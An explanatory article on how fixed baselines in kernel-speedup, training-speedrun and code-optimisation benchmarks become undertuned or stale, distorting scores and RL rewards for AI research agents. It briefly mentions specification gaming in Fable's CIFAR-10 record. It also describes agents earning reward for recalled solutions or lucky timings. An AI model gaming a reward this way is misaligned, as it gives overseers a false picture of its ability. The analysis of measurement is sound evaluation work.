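# How Fixed Baselines Go Out of Date and Limit Rewards for AI Research Agents

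## How a fixed baseline turns a result into a reward

An AI research agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on research problems. It reads and edits code, runs experiments and decides from the results what to try next. Developers test and train these agents on machine-learning tasks with a numerical outcome, such as a program's running time or a trained model's accuracy. A running time is hard to interpret on its own, so the task's designer compares it with a baseline, a result from an earlier run that marks the start of the scale. Designers usually prepare the baseline once and keep it, while software libraries, hardware and published methods continue to improve. The baseline's quality is also limited by how much effort the designer could put into it.

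*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a set of 18 research tasks, gives each agent a working codebase, the baseline's results and a list of files it may edit. The agent proposes a change, the experiment runs with that change, and the agent uses the outcome to make its next proposal. This repeats for up to 100 rounds. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent four hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to rewrite the training code of a research repository. The rewritten code then runs from scratch for up to twelve hours, and the resulting model is compared with the one that the original code produces under the same conditions.

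Many tasks measure time. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. An evaluator can check its output and time it within seconds. Other tasks measure how long it takes to train a model to a target loss (a measure of its error) or a target accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, Anthropic's model Fable cut the record for such a run from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, according to the post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

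### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule divides the baseline's time $T_b$ by the time $T_k$ of the agent's program:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_b}{T_k}$$

If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and a kernel takes 1, the kernel's speedup is 2×. The baseline scores 1×, and anything slower scores less. The score is uncapped, meaning that only the hardware limits how high it can go.

Ratios suit running times better than they suit accuracy, where a rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors and yet gives a ratio of only 1.06. For such quantities designers often add a second fixed point, a reference solution: a good result by the designer or another expert. Baseline and reference solution are both anchors, results that pin down a point of the scale. With $J$ for the agent's result, the normalized gap is

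$$s = \frac{J - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{base}}}$$

The baseline scores 0 and the reference solution 1. The formula also works for quantities where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator then change sign together. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human authors' gain, or 0.15 on this scale. The formula requires a reference that beats the baseline. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) sets 0 at a bare language model and 1 at a specialist model, and restricts its score to tasks where the specialist is better.

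As written, the normalized gap $s$ is uncapped, so a result better than the reference scores above 1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale that keeps such values. Other designers use a capped score, $\min(s, 1)$, which gives full marks for matching the reference solution and nothing extra for beating it.

The third rule reduces the result to one bit:

$$\text{pass} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result reaches the bar} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

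A pass/fail reward has the same maximum wherever the designer sets the threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, describe a task in which an agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and then discards the time. They found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents, compare a measured quantity with a threshold this way. They favour a score based on logarithms of ratios, which lets agents score above the reference.

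### KernelBench and fast_p

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 pieces of code written in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. A language model receives one piece and writes a faster replacement. The evaluator compares the outputs of the two programs on five random inputs and, if they match, times both, taking the mean of 100 runs. The summary score is

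$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

which is the share of all $N$ tasks for which the model wrote a correct kernel more than $p$ times faster than PyTorch. With $p = 0$ it is simply the share of correct kernels. With $p = 1$, the setting on which Ouyang and colleagues concentrated, a kernel must be correct and faster than the baseline.

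Although fast_p is based on speedup, it scores each task as pass/fail, with the threshold at $p$. Under fast_1, a kernel 1% faster than PyTorch counts the same as one ten times faster. In February 2025 this hardly mattered, since the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. A year later, *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a model whose kernels were faster on 98.4% of them, which leaves almost no room for fast_1 to register further improvement. Ouyang and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested raising $p$ as models improved.

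The percentage for the same set of kernels also depends on which PyTorch mode they are compared against. The default mode, Eager, executes operations one after another, while torch.compile first analyses the whole computation and merges steps where it can. Of the kernels that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the middle difficulty level, 24% were correct and faster than Eager, 19% were correct and faster than torch.compile in its default configuration, and 8% were correct and faster than torch.compile with its more aggressive "max-autotune" setting. On the easiest level, switching to torch.compile had the opposite effect. DeepSeek R1's percentage rose from 12% against Eager to 38% against default torch.compile, which has a fixed overhead that is large relative to the running time of very small kernels.

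### From test score to reward

In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number, the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A speedup is convenient for this purpose because a computer can produce it without human judgement. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks with the reward

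$$S = \left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right) \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{correct})$$

so that an incorrect kernel earns nothing and a correct one earns 0.3 plus its speedup. They then tested the model on 100 other tasks, most of them newly written in the same format, and reported that mean speedup over PyTorch Eager had risen from 0.53× to 1.10×. One ratio, with one kind of baseline underneath, served as both the lesson and the exam.

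Later projects limited the speedup ratio or replaced it. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) clips the speedup at 3×, partly because a timing error could otherwise produce an enormous reward and partly because language models seldom exceeded 3× at the time. By November 2026, *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reported agent-written kernels 4.40 times faster than the baseline across 209 problems. It used a different benchmark, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a limit of 3× no longer looks generous. Dai and colleagues dropped the raw ratio, arguing that it favours tasks where large speedups are easy to achieve. Their reward is −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for a kernel more than 5% faster than Eager and 3 for one that also beats torch.compile by that margin. Chi and colleagues argue against a simple pass/fail reward because most attempts at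 hard tasks fall short of the threshold, and giving them all zero leaves the model nothing to learn from.

The baseline's exact value matters less under plain speedup than under rules with a clip or a bar. Under plain speedup, two kernels for the same task score $T_b/T_1$ and $T_b/T_2$, so the ratio of their scores is $T_2/T_1$ whatever the baseline was. The training method that Baronio and colleagues used also subtracts the average reward of all attempts at a task and divides by the spread of those rewards, which would cancel any constant factor. A baseline that takes twice as long as it should would therefore leave correct kernels in the same order and change only the balance between speed and the fixed 0.3 for correctness. Under the other rules, the same baseline lets a kernel reach the 3× clip after a real gain of 1.5×, and a kernel can clear a 5% bar while taking almost twice as long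 as a proper baseline would.

### Why designers freeze the baseline

One reason to use a fixed baseline is to save computation. Each training step in Kevin's final run covered 8 tasks, with 16 parallel series of 4 attempts for each task, or 512 kernels in total. With a fixed baseline, scoring a correct kernel means timing it and doing one division. Searching for the best currently available program each time would be a research project in itself. In AI4AI-Bench, a single baseline run can occupy a processor for twelve hours, and repeating it for each of the study's 290 attempts would roughly double the computation needed for scoring.

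A moving baseline would also make scores from different months incomparable. The Beam model's developers updated their upper anchor as stronger models appeared, and they acknowledge in their report that aggregate scores are directly comparable only under the same set of references. A shifting scale causes another problem in reinforcement learning, because a fall in average reward might mean that the model had got worse or that someone had raised the standard.

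Finally, a fixed baseline helps make scores repeatable. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) locks the processor's clock speed, clears its cache and runs every kernel in a separate process so that the same program gets the same time on each run. The program's score could still change if the baseline time changed from one week to the next. The benchmark ties its scoring baseline to a particular release and pairs it with an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows.

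A designer can fix a baseline by storing either its running time or its code. A designer who stores a time, such as 100 seconds, divides every later result by that number. A designer who stores the code times it again on whatever machine runs the agent's version. KernelBench's evaluator times both programs, and Dong and colleagues recommend the same procedure with dated anchors. Timing both programs on the same machine removes much of the effect of faster hardware, but it doesn't improve the stored code.

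### Where a speedup comes from

Suppose a designer writes a program that trains a small model to a target loss in 100 seconds, and stores that time as the baseline. The designer then carefully tunes the settings, which cuts the time to 60 seconds, and records that as the reference solution. Two years later, the original program takes 80 seconds because the library it uses has become faster. It takes 50 seconds when well tuned for the new library, and 32 seconds with techniques that other researchers have published since. An agent then attempts the task and reaches 25 seconds.

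| Program | Time | Gain over the row above | Speedup | Normalized gap | Pass (60 s or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline as recorded | 100 s | – | 1× | 0 | no |
| Same code, newer library | 80 s | 1.25 | 1.25× | 0.5 | no |
| Well tuned | 50 s | 1.6 | 2× | 1.25 | yes |
| With published techniques | 32 s | 1.5625 | 3.125× | 1.7 | yes |
| The agent's program | 25 s | 1.28 | 4× | 1.875 | yes |

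The agent's 4× speedup is the product of four factors, 1.25 × 1.6 × 1.5625 × 1.28. Only the last factor goes beyond what people already knew how to do, and it accounts for 7 of the 75 seconds saved. Even 1.28 is an upper limit on the agent's originality, since some of it may come from finer tuning or a lucky run. A pass/fail reward, or a normalized gap capped at 1, would have given full credit at 50 seconds to an agent that had only updated a library and adjusted some settings.

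The 4× figure is accurate. Someone who still runs the 100-second program would get exactly that speedup, and finding and combining known improvements is useful work. But it doesn't measure discovery. Measuring discovery requires the 32-second figure, which no one has until someone who knows the recent literature builds that program.

The factor for each known improvement also depends on the order in which one counts them. The table counts the library first, which gives factors of 1.25 for the library and 1.6 for tuning. If tuning on the old library comes first, its factor is 100/60, or about 1.67, and the new library's factor is 60/50, or 1.2. The product is 2 in both cases, and neither order is the correct one. The agent's factor of 1.28 stays the same in any order, provided that the 32-second program already combines all the known improvements.

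### Two separate faults

Counting in order of date is still worthwhile because it separates two faults that a single speedup combines. Anyone willing to adjust the settings could have gained the factor of 1.67 on the day the designer recorded the baseline. The step from 60 to 32 seconds, a factor of 1.875, became possible only later, through the new library and the new publications. The first fault is that the baseline was undertuned, limited from the start by the time and skill its designer put in. The second is that it has become stale, worse than what the same modest effort would produce with today's tools and knowledge.

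The designer's limits also affect the top of the scale. A 60-second reference solution is the best that one person managed in the time available. If the score is capped at the reference, an agent earns no extra reward for beating it, even on the first day, before any library has changed.

KernelBench had the first kind of fault. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that its PyTorch baseline ran with a setting called TF32 switched off, although one line of code turns it on and NVIDIA's chips had supported it for years. On the middle difficulty level, switching it on reduced the average speedup of kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.67× to 0.88×, so kernels that had appeared faster than PyTorch were slower on average. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger baseline in *FastKernels*, the kernels that ship in production software for running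 AI models. This leaves less slack at first, but unless someone updates the baseline, it falls behind each time that software's developers release a faster version.

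## How new software and hardware change what a baseline measures

A software or hardware upgrade can change either of the two running times that a speedup compares. The effect on an agent's score depends on whether the designer froze a recorded time, the baseline's code, or the code and its software environment (the exact version of every library and compiler it uses).

### Three things a designer can freeze

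*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. For each of its 1,060 test cases, it stores the baseline's running time in microseconds, measured once under a particular release of CANN, Huawei's software for those chips. KernelBench instead stores the baseline's code and re-times it. FastKernels (Oliaro and colleagues) fixes the environment as well as the code. It pins the exact revision of every reference library for each type of GPU and runs the baseline beside the agent's kernel.

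Suppose a baseline takes 10 milliseconds (ms) and an agent's kernel takes 5 ms, a speedup of 2×. A new library release then cuts the baseline's time to 8 ms. The kernel doesn't use the library, so it still takes 5 ms. Later the evaluator buys a newer chip, on which the kernel takes 4 ms. The baseline takes 5 ms on that chip with the new library, but 8 ms with the old one, which has no code written for the chip. The table gives the scores for the agent's kernel and for an agent that returns the baseline code unedited.

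| What the designer froze | Agent's kernel, new library | Unedited code, new library | Agent's kernel, new chip | Unedited code, new chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded time | 10/5 = 2× | 10/8 = 1.25× | 10/4 = 2.5× | 10/5 = 2× |
| Code | 8/5 = 1.6× | 1× | 5/4 = 1.25× | 1× |
| Code and environment | 10/5 = 2× | 1× | 8/4 = 2× | 1× |

When the baseline is a recorded time, the kernel's score appears stable because it stays at 2× after the library upgrade, but the unedited code now scores 1.25×, and 2× on the new chip. An agent that changed nothing would therefore earn a reward meant for beating the baseline by 5%.

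Re-running the unedited code removes this unearned credit, because that code then always scores 1×. But the kernel's score falls from 2× to 1.6× and then to 1.25×, even though the kernel hasn't changed. How far it falls depends on how much work the kernel leaves to the library. If library calls took 2 of the kernel's 5 ms and also became 1.25 times faster, the kernel would take 4.6 ms after the library upgrade and score 1.74× instead of 1.6×.

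A frozen environment keeps the score at 2× and the unedited code at 1×. But the 2× is then a speedup over software that fewer and fewer people run, and on the new chip, part of it comes from the old library's lack of support for that chip. The agent also can't use any features added to the library since the freeze.

Old environments can also stop working. When Oliaro and colleagues ran a four-month-old release of one library on NVIDIA's B200 chip, six models would not load until the team installed a specific version of another package. Conversely, stored code may not work with a newer library. One of their comparisons failed because a library's interface had changed, and it needed a two-line fix.

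Gao and colleagues argue that speedup over a software baseline is unsuitable for a benchmark meant to last for years, because the software keeps changing. In their hypothetical example, a kernel that scored 2× against last quarter's CANN may score only 1.4× against a faster successor, even though the kernel has not changed. This would mean that the baseline became 1.43 times faster in a single quarter. The score falls only if someone times the baseline again. CANN Bench ships with recorded baseline times, so the kernel would keep its 2× until the benchmark's maintainers update those times, and they plan a tool to do this.

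### Four months of vLLM

Drift is a change over time in a baseline's measured result, caused by new software or hardware. Oliaro and colleagues measured it for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, which supplies many of FastKernels' reference kernels. They compared version 0.18.0, released on 20 March 2026, with version 0.26.0, released 127 days later on 25 July. They ran identical workloads on the 13 reference models that both versions support, using machines with eight H200 chips and machines with eight of the newer B200s.

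The results are drift coefficients, the factors by which the newer release outperforms the older one. A value above 1 means the newer release is faster. Throughput is the amount of work done per second, and latency is the time a request takes.

| Model family | Models | H200 throughput | H200 latency | B200 throughput | B200 latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3 | 1.09× | 1.08× | 1.44× | 1.37× |
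| Linear attention, state-space and hybrid models | 5 | 1.15× | 1.03× | 1.14× | 1.18× |
| Models for images and text | 4 | 0.98× | 1.05× | 1.01× | 1.07× |
| Audio | 1 | 1.02× | 1.02× | 1.02× | 1.07× |
| Median model | 13 | 1.03× | 1.01× | 1.07× | 1.09× |

The median model's throughput rose only 3% on the H200 and 7% on the B200. At that pace, the gains over a year would be about 9% and 21%, but one interval for one program is weak evidence of a rate.

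Even a few per cent of drift can matter when compared with what agents achieve. Oliaro and colleagues installed kernels from five agents in complete models on B200s. The best overall speedup was 1.25×, and language-model serving stayed within 6% of its speed with the production kernels. Typical drift on the B200 over four months is therefore about as large as the agents' effect on language-model serving.

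Individual models can change much more than their family's average. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became 2.8 times faster on the B200 but only 1.04 times faster on the H200. This model accounts for most of the 1.44× in the table. If that figure is a geometric mean, the other two language models gained about 3% each, so 1.44× is far from the gain of any of the three. This matters because Oliaro and colleagues propose dividing old speedups by the family's coefficient to estimate speedups over the newer release.

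One model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which handles images and text, lost 17% of its throughput on one type of chip and 13% on the other. If an agent's kernels only matched the March release on this model, they would appear about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast as the July release. Newer software usually makes a baseline harder to beat, but anyone who assumes it always does will sometimes correct a score in the wrong direction.

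### Why new chips and number formats drift most

A manufacturer can sell a chip before programmers have written good kernels for it. Until they do, libraries often fall back on general routines that give correct results but leave much of the chip idle. Replacing each of these routines with a specialised kernel can improve performance a lot. On an older chip, programmers have already made most of these improvements, so there is little headroom (distance to the best possible result) left.

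A new number format requires another round of software optimization. The weights of gpt-oss-120b use MXFP4, which stores each number in four bits and adds a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers. The B200, part of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, can multiply four-bit numbers directly, whereas on the H200 software first has to convert the weights to a wider format. Direct multiplication could bring a large gain on the B200, but only once vLLM had kernels that used it well. Oliaro and colleagues attribute the 2.8× to improved support for MXFP4 on Blackwell. Their comparison comes close to a controlled experiment, since the model, the workloads and the two vLLM releases were the same on both chips.

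New model designs seem to have a similar effect. Linear-attention and state-space models, which replace the standard attention mechanism with ones that need less computation, gained 15% in throughput even on the older H200. Programmers have had less time to optimise these designs than ordinary transformers, which may explain why the software for them still had more room for improvement.

An agent's largest speedups are likely to come from the same places, for the same reason. Suppose an agent had made gpt-oss-120b run twice as fast as it did on the March release, on both chips. Against the July release, its kernels would score 1.92× on the H200 and 0.71× on the B200. On the B200, the agent would have made only part of the improvement that vLLM's developers later made, while on the H200 it would have found a speedup that they had not. Scores against the March release would not show this difference,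 because they would be 2× on both chips. Oliaro and colleagues conclude that FastKernels needs a new release at least every four months, and sooner on newer hardware.

### The same kernels on another machine

Timing two programs on the same machine often fails to cancel out the machine's speed, because switching machines can speed up one program more than the other. Arithmetic speed may limit one program while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip moves data to and from its memory, limits the other, and chips differ in their ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. PyTorch also chooses different internal routines on different chips.

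Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, could not directly compare their kernel-writing system's speedups with published ones, because PyTorch's own running times depend on the hardware. They used an RTX A6000, an older NVIDIA design than the H100 used to measure the speedups of two earlier systems, the AI CUDA Engineer and robust-kbench. Most earlier projects had published average speedups without the kernels, but these two systems' best kernels were available, so Wiedemann and colleagues ran them again on the A6000.

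For the AI CUDA Engineer they used 20 tasks from KernelBench's easiest level and 20 from its middle level:

| Tasks | Mean speedup, H100 | Mean speedup, A6000 | Faster than PyTorch, H100 | Faster than PyTorch, A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 1.42× | 1.01× | 70% | 40% |
| Middle level | 1.59× | 1.61× | 100% | 85% |

On the easiest level, a 42% average advantage over PyTorch disappeared. On the middle level, the average barely moved even though results on individual tasks changed. A matrix multiplication followed by two simple operations fell from 1.91× to 0.95×, while a convolution followed by four other operations rose from 1.39× to 2.33×. A stable average on a new machine therefore doesn't prove that the individual tasks still measure the same thing.

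The two sets of measurements differed in software and timing procedure as well as in the chip. Wiedemann and colleagues used PyTorch 2.9, a later version than the developers of the original kernels had, and timed the kernels with their own procedure. In some of the robust-kbench tasks, the timing procedure matters most. For operations that compute gradients, they timed the agent's kernel alone, but could time PyTorch's version only with the overhead of its gradient machinery. One of these speedups rose from 1.2× to 9.7×, but because of this mismatch, the increase is weak evidence about the A6000's effect.

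Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the chip. They ran their system on the same 20 middle-level tasks on two Intel GPUs, one built into a laptop processor and one on a separate card, and timed each set of kernels on both. On each GPU, 70% of the kernels optimised for it beat their counterparts from the other GPU, so in at least 40% of the pairs, each kernel was faster on the GPU it was optimised for. A kernel tuned for one chip thus tends to run slower on another chip than a kernel tuned for that chip, which is why the agent's kernel in the example above gained less from the new chip than the baseline did.

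### Drift and noise

Two runs of the same program on the same machine also take different times, because of processor scheduling, the contents of the cache and competition for memory. This noise scatters results in both directions around a stable value. Averaging helps because the uncertainty of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs. Drift moves the value itself, so averaging a hundred runs of the July release won't recover the March result. It will only give a more precise measurement of the gap between them. A difference between two chips is also repeatable, but it becomes drift only when an evaluator switches from one chip to the other.

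The usual way to tell drift from noise is to compare the change between versions with the spread of repeated runs. In the vLLM measurements, latency varied by less than 1% between repetitions. Throughput came from a single timed run per workload, but when Oliaro and colleagues repeated the measurement three times for Qwen3-VL-235B, the results agreed within 1.5%. That model's loss of 13 to 17% and the 2.8× gain of gpt-oss-120b are clearly drift. The median latency change of 1% on the H200 is too small to distinguish from noise.

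Noise and drift also harm training in different ways. Noise makes the reward too high for some attempts at a task and too low for others. Most of this error cancels out over many attempts, although an agent that keeps the best of many timings will still select the lucky ones. Drift in a stored baseline favours or penalises every attempt at a task by the same factor, so more attempts don't remove it, and the factor differs from task to task.

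### Replaying 740 reference patches

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether reference solutions keep their speed advantage on a different machine. It audits three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, in which an agent has to make a real software project run faster without breaking it. Each task comes with a reference patch, a set of code changes that made the original program faster when the benchmark's designers tested it.

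Chen and colleagues ran all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, with three rounds on each, for a total of 12 trials per patch. Every machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but the processors came from both Intel and AMD, and from generations that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. The audit used two criteria. The easier one was that the patched program had to be faster than the original in all 12 trials. The harder one was the rule that each benchmark's designers had originally used to admit the task. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on the selected tests, with some allowance for tasks that have few of them. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires a saving larger than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time.

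| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 trials | Admission rule met in all 12 | Median change in running time | Median spread across trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

In total, 609 of the 740 patches were faster everywhere, and 461 still met their benchmark's own rule. Requiring success in all 12 trials is strict, and Chen and colleagues accept that it may exclude usable tasks. Most of GSO's references still have some value despite its low count, since 91 of them beat the original program every time. A patch is excluded if its speedup on one selected test falls below the limit on one machine.

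SWE-Perf has a more basic weakness, which is that its typical reference patch speeds up the code by only 0.03%. Its timings varied least of the three benchmarks, but even small variations can turn such a gain into a loss, and better timing would not make it a useful target. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains are so small because of the choice of workload. SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, whereas the other two benchmarks use workloads chosen or generated to put the optimised code under load.

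This evidence is more about machines and noise than about drift. The spread in the table combines variation between rounds with variation between machines, and the audit didn't follow the same projects through successive library releases. But the audit does show that a reference can lose its meaning even when no time has passed. Six patches could not complete the trials. One needed external data that was missing, another needed processor instructions that not every machine has, and two needed packages missing from the software image that was supposed to include them.

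The audit's second finding concerns scoring rules. Eight agents appear on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two leaderboards disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs. The agent built on GPT-5 ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. GSO gives one point for matching the reference patch and nothing for less. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the reference patch's speedup to get a ratio $r_i$, and combines the $N$ ratios in a harmonic mean:

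$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, and a task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. A single task at the floor therefore outweighs the other 497 combined, even if the agent matches the reference on all of them. The ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's sum. When Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, which limits any task's contribution to 2, six of the eight agents changed rank. Applying GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced the number of disagreements from 9 to 6, so the scoring rules explain part of the mismatch and the tasks explain the rest.

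Their third finding is that agents have already matched most of the references. For each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed the harder test, they took the best patch from ten public submissions. It was faster than the original program on 449 tasks and matched or beat the reference on 384. No single agent did this well, but a reference that at least one agent has matched is no longer the limit of what agents can do. The best patch came close on most of the remaining 66 tasks, and on 27 of them, all in SWE-fficiency, it reached 90 to 100% of the reference's speedup. Each of those 27 would count as a match if the reference lost a tenth of its speedup on another machine and the agent's patch kept all of its own.

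## How published techniques overtake a baseline

A baseline goes out of date even if the software and hardware stay the same, because researchers keep finding better methods. Its code uses methods the designer knew when writing it. A language model trained a year later also learns from the papers, public code and discussions published since. If one of them describes a technique that halves the running time, an agent built on that model can get a 2× speedup on its first attempt.

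An agent that invented the same technique through weeks of experiments would earn the same reward as one that already knew it, because the evaluator only checks that the program is correct and measures its running time. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where training will favour writing down a known solution if that earns the same reward as research and takes less effort. The average reward may also rise when a developer switches to a base model with more recent training data, even if the new model is no better at research.

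### The NanoGPT speedrun

Papers use different data and machines, so it is usually hard to tell how far published methods have moved past a given baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, keeps both fixed and records the date of every improvement. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) set the task of training a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. Contestants can change the model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training) and almost anything else except the streams of training and test text. They must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

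The starting point was llm.c, a program the researcher Andrej Karpathy had used to reproduce a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The table shows how the record changed from there. The latest times come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | llm.c, the baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, better encoding of word positions |
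| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Modernized model architecture |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several changes to attention and to Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | Dozens of small improvements |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Lower-precision arithmetic, another optimizer, a table of token sequences |
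| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a large lookup table |

The record is now about 400 times faster than the baseline. Entries that changed only the PyTorch version account for a factor of about 1.12, so nearly all the progress came from changes to the training program.

The last step alone made the program almost 6 times faster. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often follow each short sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. A future agent that has read Brunborg's post, and whose task starts from the 39.9-second program, could score almost 6× just by copying this step.

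Much of the earlier progress also came from existing knowledge. By March 2026 contestants had gained a factor of 31. In one classification of their 77 records, techniques taken directly from a paper or a software library account for a factor of 6.7, techniques that contestants adapted for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest for only 1.6. Assigning records to these categories requires judgement, but most of the first 20 records clearly brought an old design up to date.

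Later improvements are harder for a task designer to follow. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and that many of the methods responsible had not appeared outside the contest's code repository. A designer who reads only papers would miss these methods, but a model trained on public code might know them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% of speedup in this contest. A model that remembers the finished code can reproduce the same speedup at almost no cost.

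### Turning the records into tasks

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks out of the first 21 records. Each task gives an agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. They left out the one record that came purely from a PyTorch upgrade. The score is the fraction of speedup recovered,

$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

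where $t_i$ is the time of the record that the agent starts from, $t_{i+1}$ the time of the next record and $t'_{i+1}$ the agent's own time. This is the normalized gap with one record as the baseline and its successor as the reference solution. FlexAttention, for example, cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. An agent that got from 7.2 to 6.1 minutes would recover about half of the speedup.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents worked either without help or with hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a short paper about the improvement. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled to reproduce improvements that the hints described in detail. At that time, agents often couldn't implement a technique they knew about well enough to beat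 a baseline.

A more capable agent could get very high scores on the same tasks, because the formula has no cap and each reference is only one small step ahead of its baseline. The last task's baseline takes 179.5 seconds and its reference solution takes 176, a gain of 3.5 seconds. An agent that remembered the later 39.9-second program would gain 139.6 seconds and score about 40. Even if it scored 0 on the other 18 tasks, its average would be 2.1, more than twice the speedup that the human contestants achieved.

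The best evidence on later agents comes from a different track of the contest. There, contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedule and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt in which two agents, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 training runs. The Opus 4.7 agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

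The agents reached their results largely by combining other people's work. They could read the contest's public proposals. One of these, an optimizer variant called Contra-Muon published by a human contributor, became a central part of Opus's record. Opus found it only because the team had to restart the agent, which then checked for new proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check in a separate phase, neither agent improved on the baseline. The step count would be 2,930 whether Opus had invented Contra-Muon or copied it.

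By August 2026 the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 newer and older models by how much of the gap they closed between a baseline of 3,290 steps and this record. Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, or 81.7% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Opus 4.7's result from May would score 120% against the May record, which was 300 steps below the baseline, but 52% against the August record, which was 690 steps below it.

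### Similar percentages over different baselines

The experiment behind Fable's CIFAR-10 record shows the opposite problem, where different achievements get similar scores. The task was to train a network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one A100 chip. Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, without internet access. Fable started from the fastest known program, developed by the company Hiverge, which took 1.98 seconds. The other two models could not improve on that program, so the experimenters gave them an older one, airbench, with a published time of 2.59 seconds.

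The measured reductions in training time were 22.0% for Fable, 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT-5.5, but Fable started from the Hiverge program, which was faster than the airbench program the other two started from. On the experiment's own timer, which gave longer times than the published ones, the Hiverge program took 2.16 seconds and airbench took 3.7. A 23% cut from 3.7 seconds leaves about 2.8, so Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended with programs much slower than the one Fable started with.

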